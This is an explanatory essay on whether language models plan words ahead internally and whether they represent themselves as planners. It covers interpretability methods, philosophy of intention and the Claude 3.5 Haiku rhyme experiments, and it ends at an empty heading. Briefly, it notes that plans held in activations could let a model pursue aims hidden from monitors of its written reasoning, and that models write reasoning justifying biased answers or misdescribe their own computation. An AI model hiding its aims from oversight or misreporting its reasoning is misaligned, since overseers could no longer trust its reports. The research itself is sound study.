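# Internal planning in language models and whether they represent themselves as planners

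## How a model that writes one token at a time could plan ahead

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Internal planning is the hypothesis that some models represent a word or idea that belongs later in the text, and that this representation shapes the words in between. The model does not write out the plan. Researchers also call this latent planning or implicit planning. In the best-known case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, often represents a rhyme word before it starts the line that will end in that word.

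Whether a model plans ahead is a separate question from whether it represents itself as the planner. A model could plan without representing itself that way, and different experiments bear on each question. Both sets of experiments rely on some facts about how these networks compute.

### Where a plan could be kept

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its own result, which stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold many pieces of information at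 once.

The model alternates between two kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. A head at the current position computes a weight for every position so far, mixes their vectors according to those weights and adds the result to the current position's stream.

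Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at each position stays the same as the text grows. In practice, software stores what later attention will need from that state. Suppose that at the end of a line of verse, layer 20 adds a vector that stands for the word "beer". Nine tokens later, a head in layer 21 can still copy that vector into the position where the model is about to produce a word, so the tokens in between don't have to carry it.

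Information computed at layer 20 can directly affect later positions only at layer 21 or higher, because a position's state at one layer depends on the states of that position and earlier ones at the layer below. It can reach a lower layer of a later position, such as layer 5, only through a written token, which enters the network at the bottom.

### Why next-token training can reward preparation

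The architecture allows a model to plan, but it is less obvious why training would teach it to. Developers train a model by comparing its prediction at each position with the token that follows. The size of the error is the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the total loss over all positions.

Training minimizes the total loss across all positions, so later losses can affect what the network computes earlier. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) show how by treating each position *i* as if it had its own weights θᵢ. The loss ℓⱼ at a later position *j* depends on θᵢ because attention at *j* draws on the state at *i*. The full training signal is then the sum, over every *i* and every *j* ≥ *i*, of the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ. Terms with *j* = *i* improve the immediate prediction, while terms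 with *j* > *i* change the computation at *i* to reduce later errors. In a real transformer, all positions share the same weights, and both kinds of term adjust them. The computation at a given position can therefore serve later tokens as well as the next one, even though each loss concerns only one next token.

This makes preparation possible but doesn't show that it happens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why early states help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position *i* because it will be useful later, even though it is useless at *i*. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the present prediction happen to be the ones that help later. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models by blocking the training signal from later losses to earlier states, and compared these with ordinary models.

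The first experiment used an artificial task designed to require preparation. The input is a series of random numbers. Usually the right answer is just the current number, but with probability *p* it is a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives, before the sine is needed. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this. At *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model still computed the sines at *p* = 0.01, when each had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed.

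The result was much weaker on real text. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A baseline that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of earlier text without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained a network that received the ordinary model's earlier states but only had to predict the next token. It did hardly better than the ordinary model (3.26), which suggests that ordinary training sacrifices little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. They interpret these results as favouring breadcrumbs at that scale. In a family of larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopic model's disadvantage grew with size. All these models are small by present standards, and the training sequences were only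 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead preparation could help.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route. Because all positions share weights, a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it has no use, without the model preparing for later tokens. They also trained myopic models, on simple children's stories, and found a far bigger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for the myopic models against 2.53 for ordinary ones. The difference between the two studies may be partly due to how each team cut the training signal. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that make earlier states available to attention, whereas Rofin and colleagues stopped the signal before it reached those weights. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally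 well from both kinds of model, so the myopic models did not lack simple syntax.

The same paper contains the best evidence against reading too much planning into ordinary text. Rofin and colleagues removed each feature in turn from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also fitted a linear map from the model's states to tokens up to five places ahead. The map tended to rely on features with mostly immediate effects, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning. That seems fair for average text, but the evidence is weaker for rhymes, because a plan for the last word of a line is rare in a general corpus and need not lie along directions that one linear map picks out.

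How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before the first output token carries about each later token. For strings generated by a formal grammar, where local rules settle most choices, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, where an early step can lead to a dead end, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for later tokens too.

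### Reading and altering activations

Loss comparisons give no information about any particular plan, so researchers who want to study one have to look at the activations, the numbers a model computes on a given text. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features, which are directions or units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a rhyme sound. An active feature is evidence that the model represents the concept, but it doesn't show what the representation does. People also have to guess each feature's label from the passages where it is most active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that they mislabelled features even for two-digit addition, where they could check every case.

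One way to obtain features is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer using a small number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the usual form. The transcoder computes feature activations **z** = *f*(W_enc **h** + b_enc) from the MLP's input **h**, then computes an approximate output W_dec **z** + b_dec. The matrices W and offsets b are learned, *f* is a nonlinear function, and training keeps most entries of **z** at zero. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all the layers after it. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is about 22 percent. A transcoder yields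 features that people can interpret, but it misses some of the computation and may arrive at the right output by a different mechanism from the model's own.

An attribution graph connects the parts for a single prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, possible outputs, and "error nodes" that represent what the transcoder failed to capture. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. Such a graph can suggest a route from a feature at a line break to a word at the end of the next line, but it cannot establish that the real model takes that route, so Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what moved between positions but not why attention moved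 it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to help explain why.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some fact from a model's activations, such as which rhyme is coming. If the probe succeeds on text it has not seen, the activations contain that information in some form, though the model may not use it. Predictability alone is also poor evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though there is nothing to plan.

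The remaining two methods intervene. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract one, and check how the output changes. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average activation at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtract the average for lines with another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token. If the rhyme changes as predicted, the state at that token can control the rhyme. Steering does not settle whether the model relies on the same direction without intervention, and larger changes to the activations leave more doubt. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength to turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym.

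In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, records activations from one run and inserts them at the corresponding place in the other. If the second output moves towards the first, the inserted activations carry some of the information that distinguishes the two runs. The better matched the prompts are, the more precisely the experimenter can identify that information. A failed patch is hard to interpret, because another component may hold the same information.

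### Improvisation, forward planning and backward planning

Take an invented couplet:

> The sailor tied his boat against the pier,
> And told the gulls a storm was drawing near.

A model that improvises writes each token of the second line from the text so far and chooses the last word only when it gets there. By then, "a storm was drawing" makes "near" likely, and the model can use attention to pick up the sound of "pier". Improvisation can produce good verse, but the model may reach the end of the line with no word that both rhymes and makes sense.

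In forward planning, the model represents "near" early, perhaps at the line break, and that representation later causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose the words leading up to "near", so it puts a storm in the line because "near" is going to end it. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both require forward and backward planning together for planning in the full sense. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin". Even then, Hanna and Ameisen would not call this backward planning unless the representation also helped to produce "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital.

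Now suppose an experimenter alters the state at the line break, suppressing "near" and adding "beer". If the model improvises, that state holds no final word to replace, and there should be no systematic shift towards "beer". With forward planning alone the last word should change and the rest of the line should not, which gives something like "And told the gulls a storm was drawing beer". If the model also plans backward, the whole line should bend towards its new ending:

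> And went ashore to buy himself a beer.

Such a result needs careful interpretation, because once the line is about a man going ashore to buy something, the text alone makes "beer" likely. To isolate the forward part, an experimenter can keep the middle of the line fixed and measure only the probability of the last word. To isolate the backward part, the experimenter can measure the probability of the intermediate words before any of them has changed. If nothing happens, the model may still be planning, because the planning site, meaning the position and layer whose activations carry the plan, might be at the word "pier" rather than the line break.

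### Plans in writing and plans in activations

Many models can also plan by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In such a chain of thought, a model might list "near", "beer" and "clear", choose one, and then write the line. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit when it is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations.

A written plan goes back in at the bottom of the network as ordinary tokens, so every layer can work on it again for each new token the model writes. An unwritten plan can only move up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can build on it before it has to produce a token.

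Anyone can read a chain of thought, or delete a line from it and see whether the answer changes, but finding a plan in activations takes the methods above. Hanna and Ameisen give this difficulty as a reason to study plans in activations, since a model could use them to pursue an aim that people monitoring its written reasoning would miss. A model can have both kinds of plan at once, and the two may not agree. For example, when experimenters bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies the answer it was already going to give.

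## Having a plan versus representing oneself as the planner

If swapping "near" for "beer" at the line break sends the sailor ashore for a drink, the experimenter has found a state that controls how the line goes, but it may have nothing to do with how the model represents itself. There are at least four claims one could make about such a state, and each includes the one before:

1. Guidance: the state influences what the model writes later.
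2. Word content: its content is that a certain word is coming.
3. Authorship: its content is that *I* will write that word.
4. Direction: its content is that I am directing the process that leads to the word.

If only the claims about guidance and word content are true of a model, it has a plan but may have no representation of itself. It represents itself as the planner if the direction claim is also true.

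### What each claim needs

A state counts as guiding later words if intervening on it changes them systematically. This test is easy to pass, because almost everything in a transformer's context influences later output. For example, the state at "sailor" makes words about the sea more likely, but few people would call that a plan.

If a state encodes a specific planned word, adding the state for "beer" should produce "beer", even in couplets that have little else in common. The state also has to distinguish a word that is coming from a word that the text is about, since a feature for beer could be active throughout an article on brewing. A state that only represents beer as a topic should make the word more likely anywhere in the line, while one that marks the ending should make it more likely mainly at the end.

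To test whether a model represents itself as the author of a planned word, an experimenter must compare a conversation where the model is about to finish a couplet with one where the user is about to finish the same couplet and the model predicts the words. If the same internal state appears in both and has the same effects, it represents only that "near" is coming, not who will write it. A difference would be some evidence that the model represents authorship, but it might only reflect the markers that chat software puts around each speaker's turn. The experimenter would have to show that the difference persists when the format changes and that it affects how the model later treats the word, for instance whether it describes a bad rhyme as its own mistake.

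Even then, the model might only be predicting its own behavior, as people can tell they are about to sneeze without directing the sneeze. To test whether the model represents itself as directing the choice of word, an experimenter would have it write the same word in two runs. In one, the model's own computation selects "near", and in the other, the experimenter forces it by steering. A state that represents the model as directing the choice should differ between the two runs. It should also affect what the model does with the plan, such as whether it can drop the rhyme when given a new instruction.

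### Theories of intention

Philosophers disagree about how many of these claims have to be true before a plan counts as an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task of the philosophy of intention is to explain what unites three forms of intention: intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. A poet who has chosen the word "near" intends to write it later, and puts a storm in the line with the further intention of leading up to it. These two forms of intention correspond fairly closely to forward and backward planning.

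In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman calls people "planning creatures" who often settle in advance on what to do, sometimes by picking one of several options they find equally attractive. The plan then guides what they do later. He rejects the idea that an intention about the future is just a combination of desires and beliefs. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) develops this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. According to his later *Rational Planning Agency*, such plans settle practical questions, raise the problem of finding means, rule out some solutions and guide action. They are also subject to norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time.

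Each norm applies to the couplet in a specific way. A writer can't consistently plan to end the same line on both "near" and "clear". If the line is to end on "near", it has to mention something that can be near. The plan should also hold up if something small goes wrong, such as an odd word in the middle of the line. An experimenter can check whether a model's states behave like this. Two candidate rhymes being active at once would not yet violate consistency, because the model may not have settled on either. It would be more of a problem if both were still influencing the line halfway through.

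Bratman's norms apply to agents, though, and an agent whose plans conflict has made a mistake. A state in a network might conform to all the norms simply because training removed whatever produced incoherent lines. So conformity is good evidence that the state works as a plan, but rather weak evidence that anyone is trying to keep to it. I also see nothing in these roles that requires the planner to represent itself.

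Theories of intention disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. Bratman holds that it doesn't. Holton (2009) mentions two of Bratman's examples in *Velleman on Intention*. Someone can intend to move a fallen tree off the drive while doubting that it will budge, or intend to stop at a bookstore while knowing how easily they forget. Holton also gives the objection that if people don't generally believe they will do what they intend, it is unclear how intentions help them coordinate, or why their intentions have to be consistent with one another.

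Several philosophers hold that intending involves a belief about what one is doing or will do, including Gilbert Harman in "Practical Reasoning" (1976), J. David Velleman in *Practical Reflection* (1989) and Kieran Setiya in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). For Velleman, an intention is itself a kind of belief, an expectation that tends to make itself true. Harman adds that an intention refers to itself. If I intend to write "near", I take it that this very intention will lead me to write it. On theories of this kind, a state that lacks authorship is not an intention, however well it controls the line. Harman's version comes close to requiring direction too.

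Language models give Bratman's side an unusual example. Software often draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so a state could steer a whole line towards "near" while the word has only a 60 percent chance of appearing. It would be odd to deny that the model had a plan because the software picks tokens at random. The objection about coordination is also weaker here. "Storm" fits with "near" because later computation draws on the same stored vector, whether or not the model has any belief about its own success. Bratman's account is therefore the better guide to what most planning experiments can show. The belief theories are useful because they specify what else an experimenter would have to find before saying that the model intends the word.

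### Representing oneself as a thinker

The most detailed counterpart to the direction claim is the "epistemic agent model" that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes in *M-Autonomy* (2015). This model is a conscious representation of the whole system as something that actively builds and controls its knowledge of the world and of itself. Its simplest human form accompanies attentional agency, the ability to control what one attends to. Cognitive agency, the ability to control deliberate thought, depends on it. A person with such a model experiences themselves choosing what to look at, rather than experiencing a representation of someone choosing.

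Metzinger separates this from mental activity that merely serves a purpose. His test for mental autonomy is veto control, the ability to suspend or end a train of thought. People lack this ability during mind-wandering, and he claims that they lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives. Automatic planning is one of his examples of mind-wandering. If he is right, people often plan without an active model of themselves as the one doing the thinking, so guidance and direction can occur separately in humans too.

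He also distinguishes having an ability from knowing that one has it. A model that dropped a planned rhyme on request would show some control over its plan, but it might not represent that control. To support the direction claim, an experimenter would need to find a state that tracks whether the model is in control, and show that the model uses that state.

Metzinger writes that mental autonomy is a functional property, defined by what causes what, so a machine could have it in principle. The epistemic agent model is harder to apply to machines because he defines it as conscious, and steering and patching can't establish that a state is conscious. They could at most reveal a state with similar content. That would support the direction claim, but it wouldn't show that the model experiences itself as anything.

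### How much people plan without noticing

Ordinary speech offers a good example of planning without awareness. In *Speaking*, Levelt (1989) divides speech production into forming a message, putting it into words and articulating it. His example is a student asked in a college interview whether *Othello* is a tragedy of circumstance or of character. After a long silence, the student replies that he doesn't know the play well enough. Levelt thinks he spent the silence on a conflict of intentions, because another interviewer had already asked nearly the same question and he had to decide whether to point this out or politely admit his ignorance again.

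That decision took attention, but on Levelt's account the wording mostly did not. Starting with "I" limited the student to verbs that could take "I" as their subject, but speakers don't think about such limits. They produce two or three words a second from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which leaves no time to weigh the alternatives consciously. Bock and Levelt (1994) likewise hold that people have no more conscious access to how they assemble a sentence's grammar than to the corresponding steps in understanding one.

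Some of this automatic work involves planning ahead. "Sixteen" on its own has its stress on the second syllable, but in "sixteen dollars" the stress moves to the first. The speaker must have some information about "dollars" before pronouncing "sixteen". This is backward planning on a very small scale, since a later word changes how the speaker pronounces the one before it, and hardly anyone notices doing it.

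Levelt argues that such lookahead is usually short. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, tested how far it can extend. They asked people to add pairs of two-digit numbers and give the result in one of three ways: the number alone, the number followed by "is the answer", or "The answer is" followed by the number. If speakers prepare only their next few words, a hard sum should not delay "The answer is", because those words are the same for every sum.

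On problems without carrying, people took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking in all three conditions. A harder tens column delayed them by about 0.2 seconds and a harder ones column by nearly 0.3, wherever the number came in the sentence. People had apparently worked out the whole sum before they started speaking.

In a second experiment, Ferreira and Swets added a deadline, with a shrinking bar on the screen and a beep when time ran out. Speakers now began after about 0.65 seconds on average. Difficulty affected both how long they waited and how long they took to say the sentence, so they did some of the calculation before speaking and some while speaking. Their accuracy did not fall. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers have some strategic control over how much they plan.

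These experiments measure planning, not awareness, though people doing mental arithmetic presumably know they are doing it. They also show only forward planning, because the words "The answer is" can precede any number. Ferreira and Swets describe a study by Meyer (1996) in which Dutch speakers produced simple sentences while hearing a distracting word. Speakers started later when the word was related in meaning to either noun in the sentence, but a word related in sound interfered only when it resembled the first noun. Speakers seem to have chosen the second noun early without yet preparing its sound, but a poet planning a rhyme needs the sound early too.

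The comparison is limited because Levelt's subject is spontaneous conversation, while someone writing verse may choose a rhyme slowly and with full attention. Still, the human case makes it unsafe to infer self-representation from well-planned wording. It also suggests that self-representation might exist at one level and not another. The student knew he was answering a question but was unaware of arranging the grammar of his answer. A model could similarly represent itself as the one answering without representing itself as the one that picked "near".

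### Planning without a symbol for oneself

A planner may not need to represent itself as the author of its plans. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), the philosopher John Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel and never hear from anyone elsewhere. When one of them sees rain and says "It is raining", the others close their windows. The remark is about Z-land, but they have no name for the place and don't need one, because it is the only place whose weather they discuss or respond to.

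A language model could have a plan without representing itself as the planner. An animal that sees food and walks towards it doesn't have to represent who is going to eat, because its eyes and legs belong to the same body. Similarly, if a model planning a couplet has an internal state for the rhyme word "near", and that state can affect only that model's output, then the state concerns what the model will write even though no part of it stands for the model. Failing to find an "I" in the activations would therefore be no reason to doubt that the model had a plan.

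The argument is weaker for a system that deals with several writers. The Z-landers would need a way to refer to their own country once they began receiving weather reports from abroad. A chat model processes text from users, documents and its own earlier turns, so keeping track of who wrote what is of some use to it. But a label such as "the assistant" might be enough for that, and having such a label doesn't amount to representing oneself.

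*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds and then loses his memory. He could read everything about the hero without realising that he was the hero. A model could likewise represent that the assistant will end its line on "near", as it might represent what a character in a novel will do next. The representation would need a more direct connection to the model's own states and actions to amount to "I will". An experimenter might put the model's words under another speaker's label and check whether the supposed self-representation follows the label or the computation that produced the words.

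The architecture limits what experiments with inserted words can find. A transformer computes the same activations from the same tokens, whoever typed them. If an experimenter inserts the word that the model would have written in that context, nothing in the activations can mark it as foreign. The model could only detect a mismatch between an inserted word and the states that came before it, which is what these experiments look for.

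### Forecasting an author or intending a word

Developers first train a language model on text that people wrote, where the next token is always the one the author chose, whatever the model predicted. During this stage, a state for "near" at the line break is useful only if it helps to predict the author's words. A model could learn even backward planning this way. If a poet plans to end a line with "near", the line is more likely to mention a storm, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can better predict the middle of the line. On this view, the model's state for "near" is a forecast of the poet's plan.

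When the model generates text, its own output takes the place of the author's, and the forecast helps to make itself true. This brings the forecast closer to an intention as Velleman understands one. But Velleman also requires the expectation to come from a desire for its fulfilment and to represent itself as coming from that desire.

An example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to separate intending from forecasting. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has taken the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has recorded them wrongly. An experimenter could create a similar mismatch by inserting a word that leads a line of verse away from its planned rhyme, "near". A system that was only forecasting should revise its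 forecast, while one that intended the rhyme should try to get back to it. However, a good forecaster of poets would also expect the poet to get back to the rhyme, so both systems might write the same line.

A better test would use a case where the model's prediction and its own choice differ. For example, the model could predict which rhyme a particular poet would use and then write its own ending. If separate internal states represented the two words, and only one controlled what the model wrote, that state would be more than a prediction of the poet's rhyme.

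Later training also weakens the forecasting view. Developers usually reward a chat model for answers it generates itself, so there is no human-written next word for it to match. Describing the model as forecasting what a helpful assistant would write is still possible, but this fits almost any output, and it is hard to see what evidence could count for or against it unless it predicts a difference in the activations or the behaviour.

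### Why a model's own statements don't decide the matter

A model might write, "I want to end on 'near', so I'll bring in a storm." Such statements have the content that the authorship and direction claims describe, but they are weak evidence for those claims. People often describe their plans in writing, and developers also train models on examples of written reasoning, so a model can learn to produce these statements at suitable moments as it learns any other pattern in text.

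Like any written plan, the sentence may lead the model to bring in the storm. But a user's note asking for a storm and an ending on "near" could have the same effect, so the word "I" may play no part in it. We also can't tell from the sentence whether the model is stating an intention or making a forecast, because a model predicting what a thoughtful poet would write could produce the same sentence.

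People's reports have a similar weakness. In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) considers a meditator who reports noticing a daydream and redirecting attention to the breath. He argues that the redirection may sometimes happen automatically, and that the meditator then wrongly describes it as something they did. Models can also be wrong about their own processing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explains its addition by a method that its activations don't show.

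A model's failure to describe itself as a planner doesn't settle whether it represents itself as one either. People assemble sentences without being able to report how they did it. A model might represent itself as directing the writing of a line but not have learned to describe that representation, or its developers might have trained it not to talk about itself in that way.

A model's statement about its plan is better evidence when it depends on the internal state it describes. An experimenter could change the planned word inside the model, leave the visible text alone, and ask the model what word is coming. If the answer changed from "near" to "beer", the model would have some access to its plan. To support the claim that the model represents itself as the plan's author, the experiment would also have to show that it gives a different kind of answer when the coming word is someone else's.

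## Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a language model plans its words comes from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, taking the most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The position of the important features convinced the researchers that the model had planned its rhyme. They had expected it to improvise. Some features would promote words that rhyme with "grab it", others would promote words that suit a story about a carrot, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both groups supported it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

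### From a rhyme sound to two candidate words

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it. Important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The graph suggests that features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which then activate features for two words that would complete the rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit". When the model is about to write the last word, these candidate features appear to strengthen other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token. The full graph also has features that promote earlier parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab", which may be why both candidates rhyme with the whole of "grab it" and not just its last syllable.

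Some parts of the graph don't fit such a simple route. For example, one feature in a late layer activates just before "rabbit" and makes that token less likely, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this adjust the model's confidence.

Both candidates were active at the line break, so the model may not have settled on "rabbit" by then. Lindsey and colleagues think that Haiku holds alternative plans in parallel, with different features for each. They also take the two candidates as a sign that the model is doing more than predicting its own output. That argument is weak by itself, because someone guessing a poet's rhyme would also keep two likely words in mind. Whether the candidates affect the line matters more, and the graph alone can't show that.

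### Effects on the last word

To find out, the researchers altered activations at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, and in other runs injected features for different words and sounds. Suppressing a feature usually meant setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. These first tests kept the rest of the second line fixed and measured only the probability of the last word, which changed strongly, as the graph predicted.

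This is the main evidence for forward planning. An animal was still the natural way to complete "His hunger was like a starving", so the visible text does not explain why the last word was no longer "rabbit". The change at the line break must have affected the last word through the model's activations.

Lindsey and colleagues then repeated one intervention at each token in turn. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while boosting a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The predicted last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

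Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features predictably worked only at the line break, since they were active nowhere else. But an experimenter can add "green" at any position, including the one just before the last word, where it would seem easiest to make the model write "green" next. Adding it there didn't work, which suggests that the feature is not simply an instruction to output the word. It seems to affect the ending because later attention heads retrieve it from the line break.

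Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, explains why the position matters by separating three claims: the effect is concentrated at one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim on its own is compatible with improvisation. If the intervention had worked only at the token just before "rabbit", it might have just biased the choice of the next word. But in Haiku, six words came between the position where it worked and the rhyme.

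Jacopin also points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't report their steering strength or a baseline, and that they swept across positions in only one poem. A strength that works at the line break might be too weak at another token. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the line break matters in this couplet, but weaker evidence that no other position does.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may store candidate rhymes at the line break because it stores many kinds of information there, not because the line break is a special place for plans. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. For example, when a user makes a harmful request, features for harmful requests are often active at the line breaks after it.

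### Effects on the words before the rhyme

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the model uses "rabbit" to choose the words that lead up to it. To test for this backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in this graph, and they promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons, such as text beginning "like a". A comparison is a sensible way for a line about a man's hunger to end in "rabbit".

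When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model continued "His hunger was" with wording that suited "habit" instead. The earlier words were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. This is the study's clearest evidence for backward planning. It also meets the standard in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which requires a single representation to do both forward and backward planning.

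Lindsey and colleagues repeated the interventions at the line break and let the model rewrite the whole second line. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. The model changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a line that ended in "habit", and with "green" injected, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

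These rewritten lines are the most striking results, but they involve both forward and backward planning. The tests that kept the line fixed are better evidence for forward planning, and the test at "like" is better evidence for backward planning. The rewritten lines also show that the two work together well enough to produce coherent verse.

In the widest test, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, as their published examples suggest, that is about 35 lines out of 50. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without intervention, Haiku continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With the "rabbit" feature, it kept its original opening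 and wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

Neither new line rhymes with "light". If the model checked the rhyme again at the last word, we might expect it to resist "green" and "rabbit" more often. Perhaps Haiku mostly settles the rhyme when it forms its candidate words, and later computation mainly carries out that choice. Or Haiku may check the rhyme again, and the injection may have been strong enough to override the check.

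### Why suppression is better evidence than injection

The 70 percent figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted. It shows that Haiku can write towards a given word, but not how often Haiku picks the last word itself before writing the line.

Injection has the same weakness. It shows that the model can use a word stored at the line break, and it would be odd for a model to have this ability if it never stored a word there. But a strong artificial signal might also work through connections that do something else in ordinary text. Some of the resulting lines don't rhyme, so the injected word doesn't have to be one that the model would consider.

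Suppression removes features that the model activated by itself, so if the ending changes, the model was relying on them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes this test in its definition of planning. It counts a feature at an earlier position as a plan for a later word only if subtracting the feature affects both that word and words in between.

Observing that the "rabbit" features were active would not show that the model relied on them. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) found information about the coming rhyme at the line boundary in three families of open models, but only one of the models they tested relied on it.

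Suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple removes it and also pushes the model away from the word it represents. A model that was improvising might therefore end the line with "habit" only because it was the next-best rhyme. The result at "like" counts against this explanation, because an improvising model would not be expected to change the middle of the line to suit a word it had not yet chosen.

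The sweep across positions suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at the same time, so the effect at the line break could come mostly from the injection. Separate sweeps for suppression and injection would show whether the model's own plan has the same precise location as the inserted one.

### What the "green" feature represents

Lindsey and colleagues call the "green" feature a planning feature, but they say in a footnote that it also responds to the word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings. Most of those contexts involve no plan to end a line with the word, so the feature can't by itself mean "this line will end in green".

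The rest of the meaning might come from where the feature is active. Haiku may use an ordinary feature for "green" and treat it as an ending when it is active at a line break in rhyming verse. The model then wouldn't need a second set of features for words that could end a line. This would also explain why the same feature had no effect on the last word when the researchers injected it elsewhere in the couplet.

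Alternatively, the feature may only make greenness a topic of the line. This would explain the meadow in the moonlight poem, but it explains less well why "green" so often came last. One could distinguish the two possibilities by counting how often the injected word appeared before the end of the line, and by repeating the injection in prose, where the end of a line has no special importance.

The model may also plan something less specific than a word. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" feature for a poem in the sample that began "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", Haiku ended its line with "a timid hare". They include this poem among their examples of success, but the ending looks more like the result of a plan to mention a certain kind of animal than a plan to write "rabbit". In normal use, the model would need to combine such a meaning with the rhyme sound, and the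 graph for the carrot couplet does contain separate features for sound.

None of this requires Haiku to represent itself. A feature that responds to "green" in other people's writing has no obvious component that represents Haiku as the one who will write the word. Other features could, but the poem experiments didn't look for them. Haiku wrote the second line in every test, so no test covered a couplet that someone else was about to finish. The results support the claim that a state at the line break guides the line and, with the reservations above, that this state represents a coming word. They don't bear on authorship or direction. Asking Haiku what it was planning would not have settled much either, since it gave a false account of how it adds numbers.

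### Limits of the method

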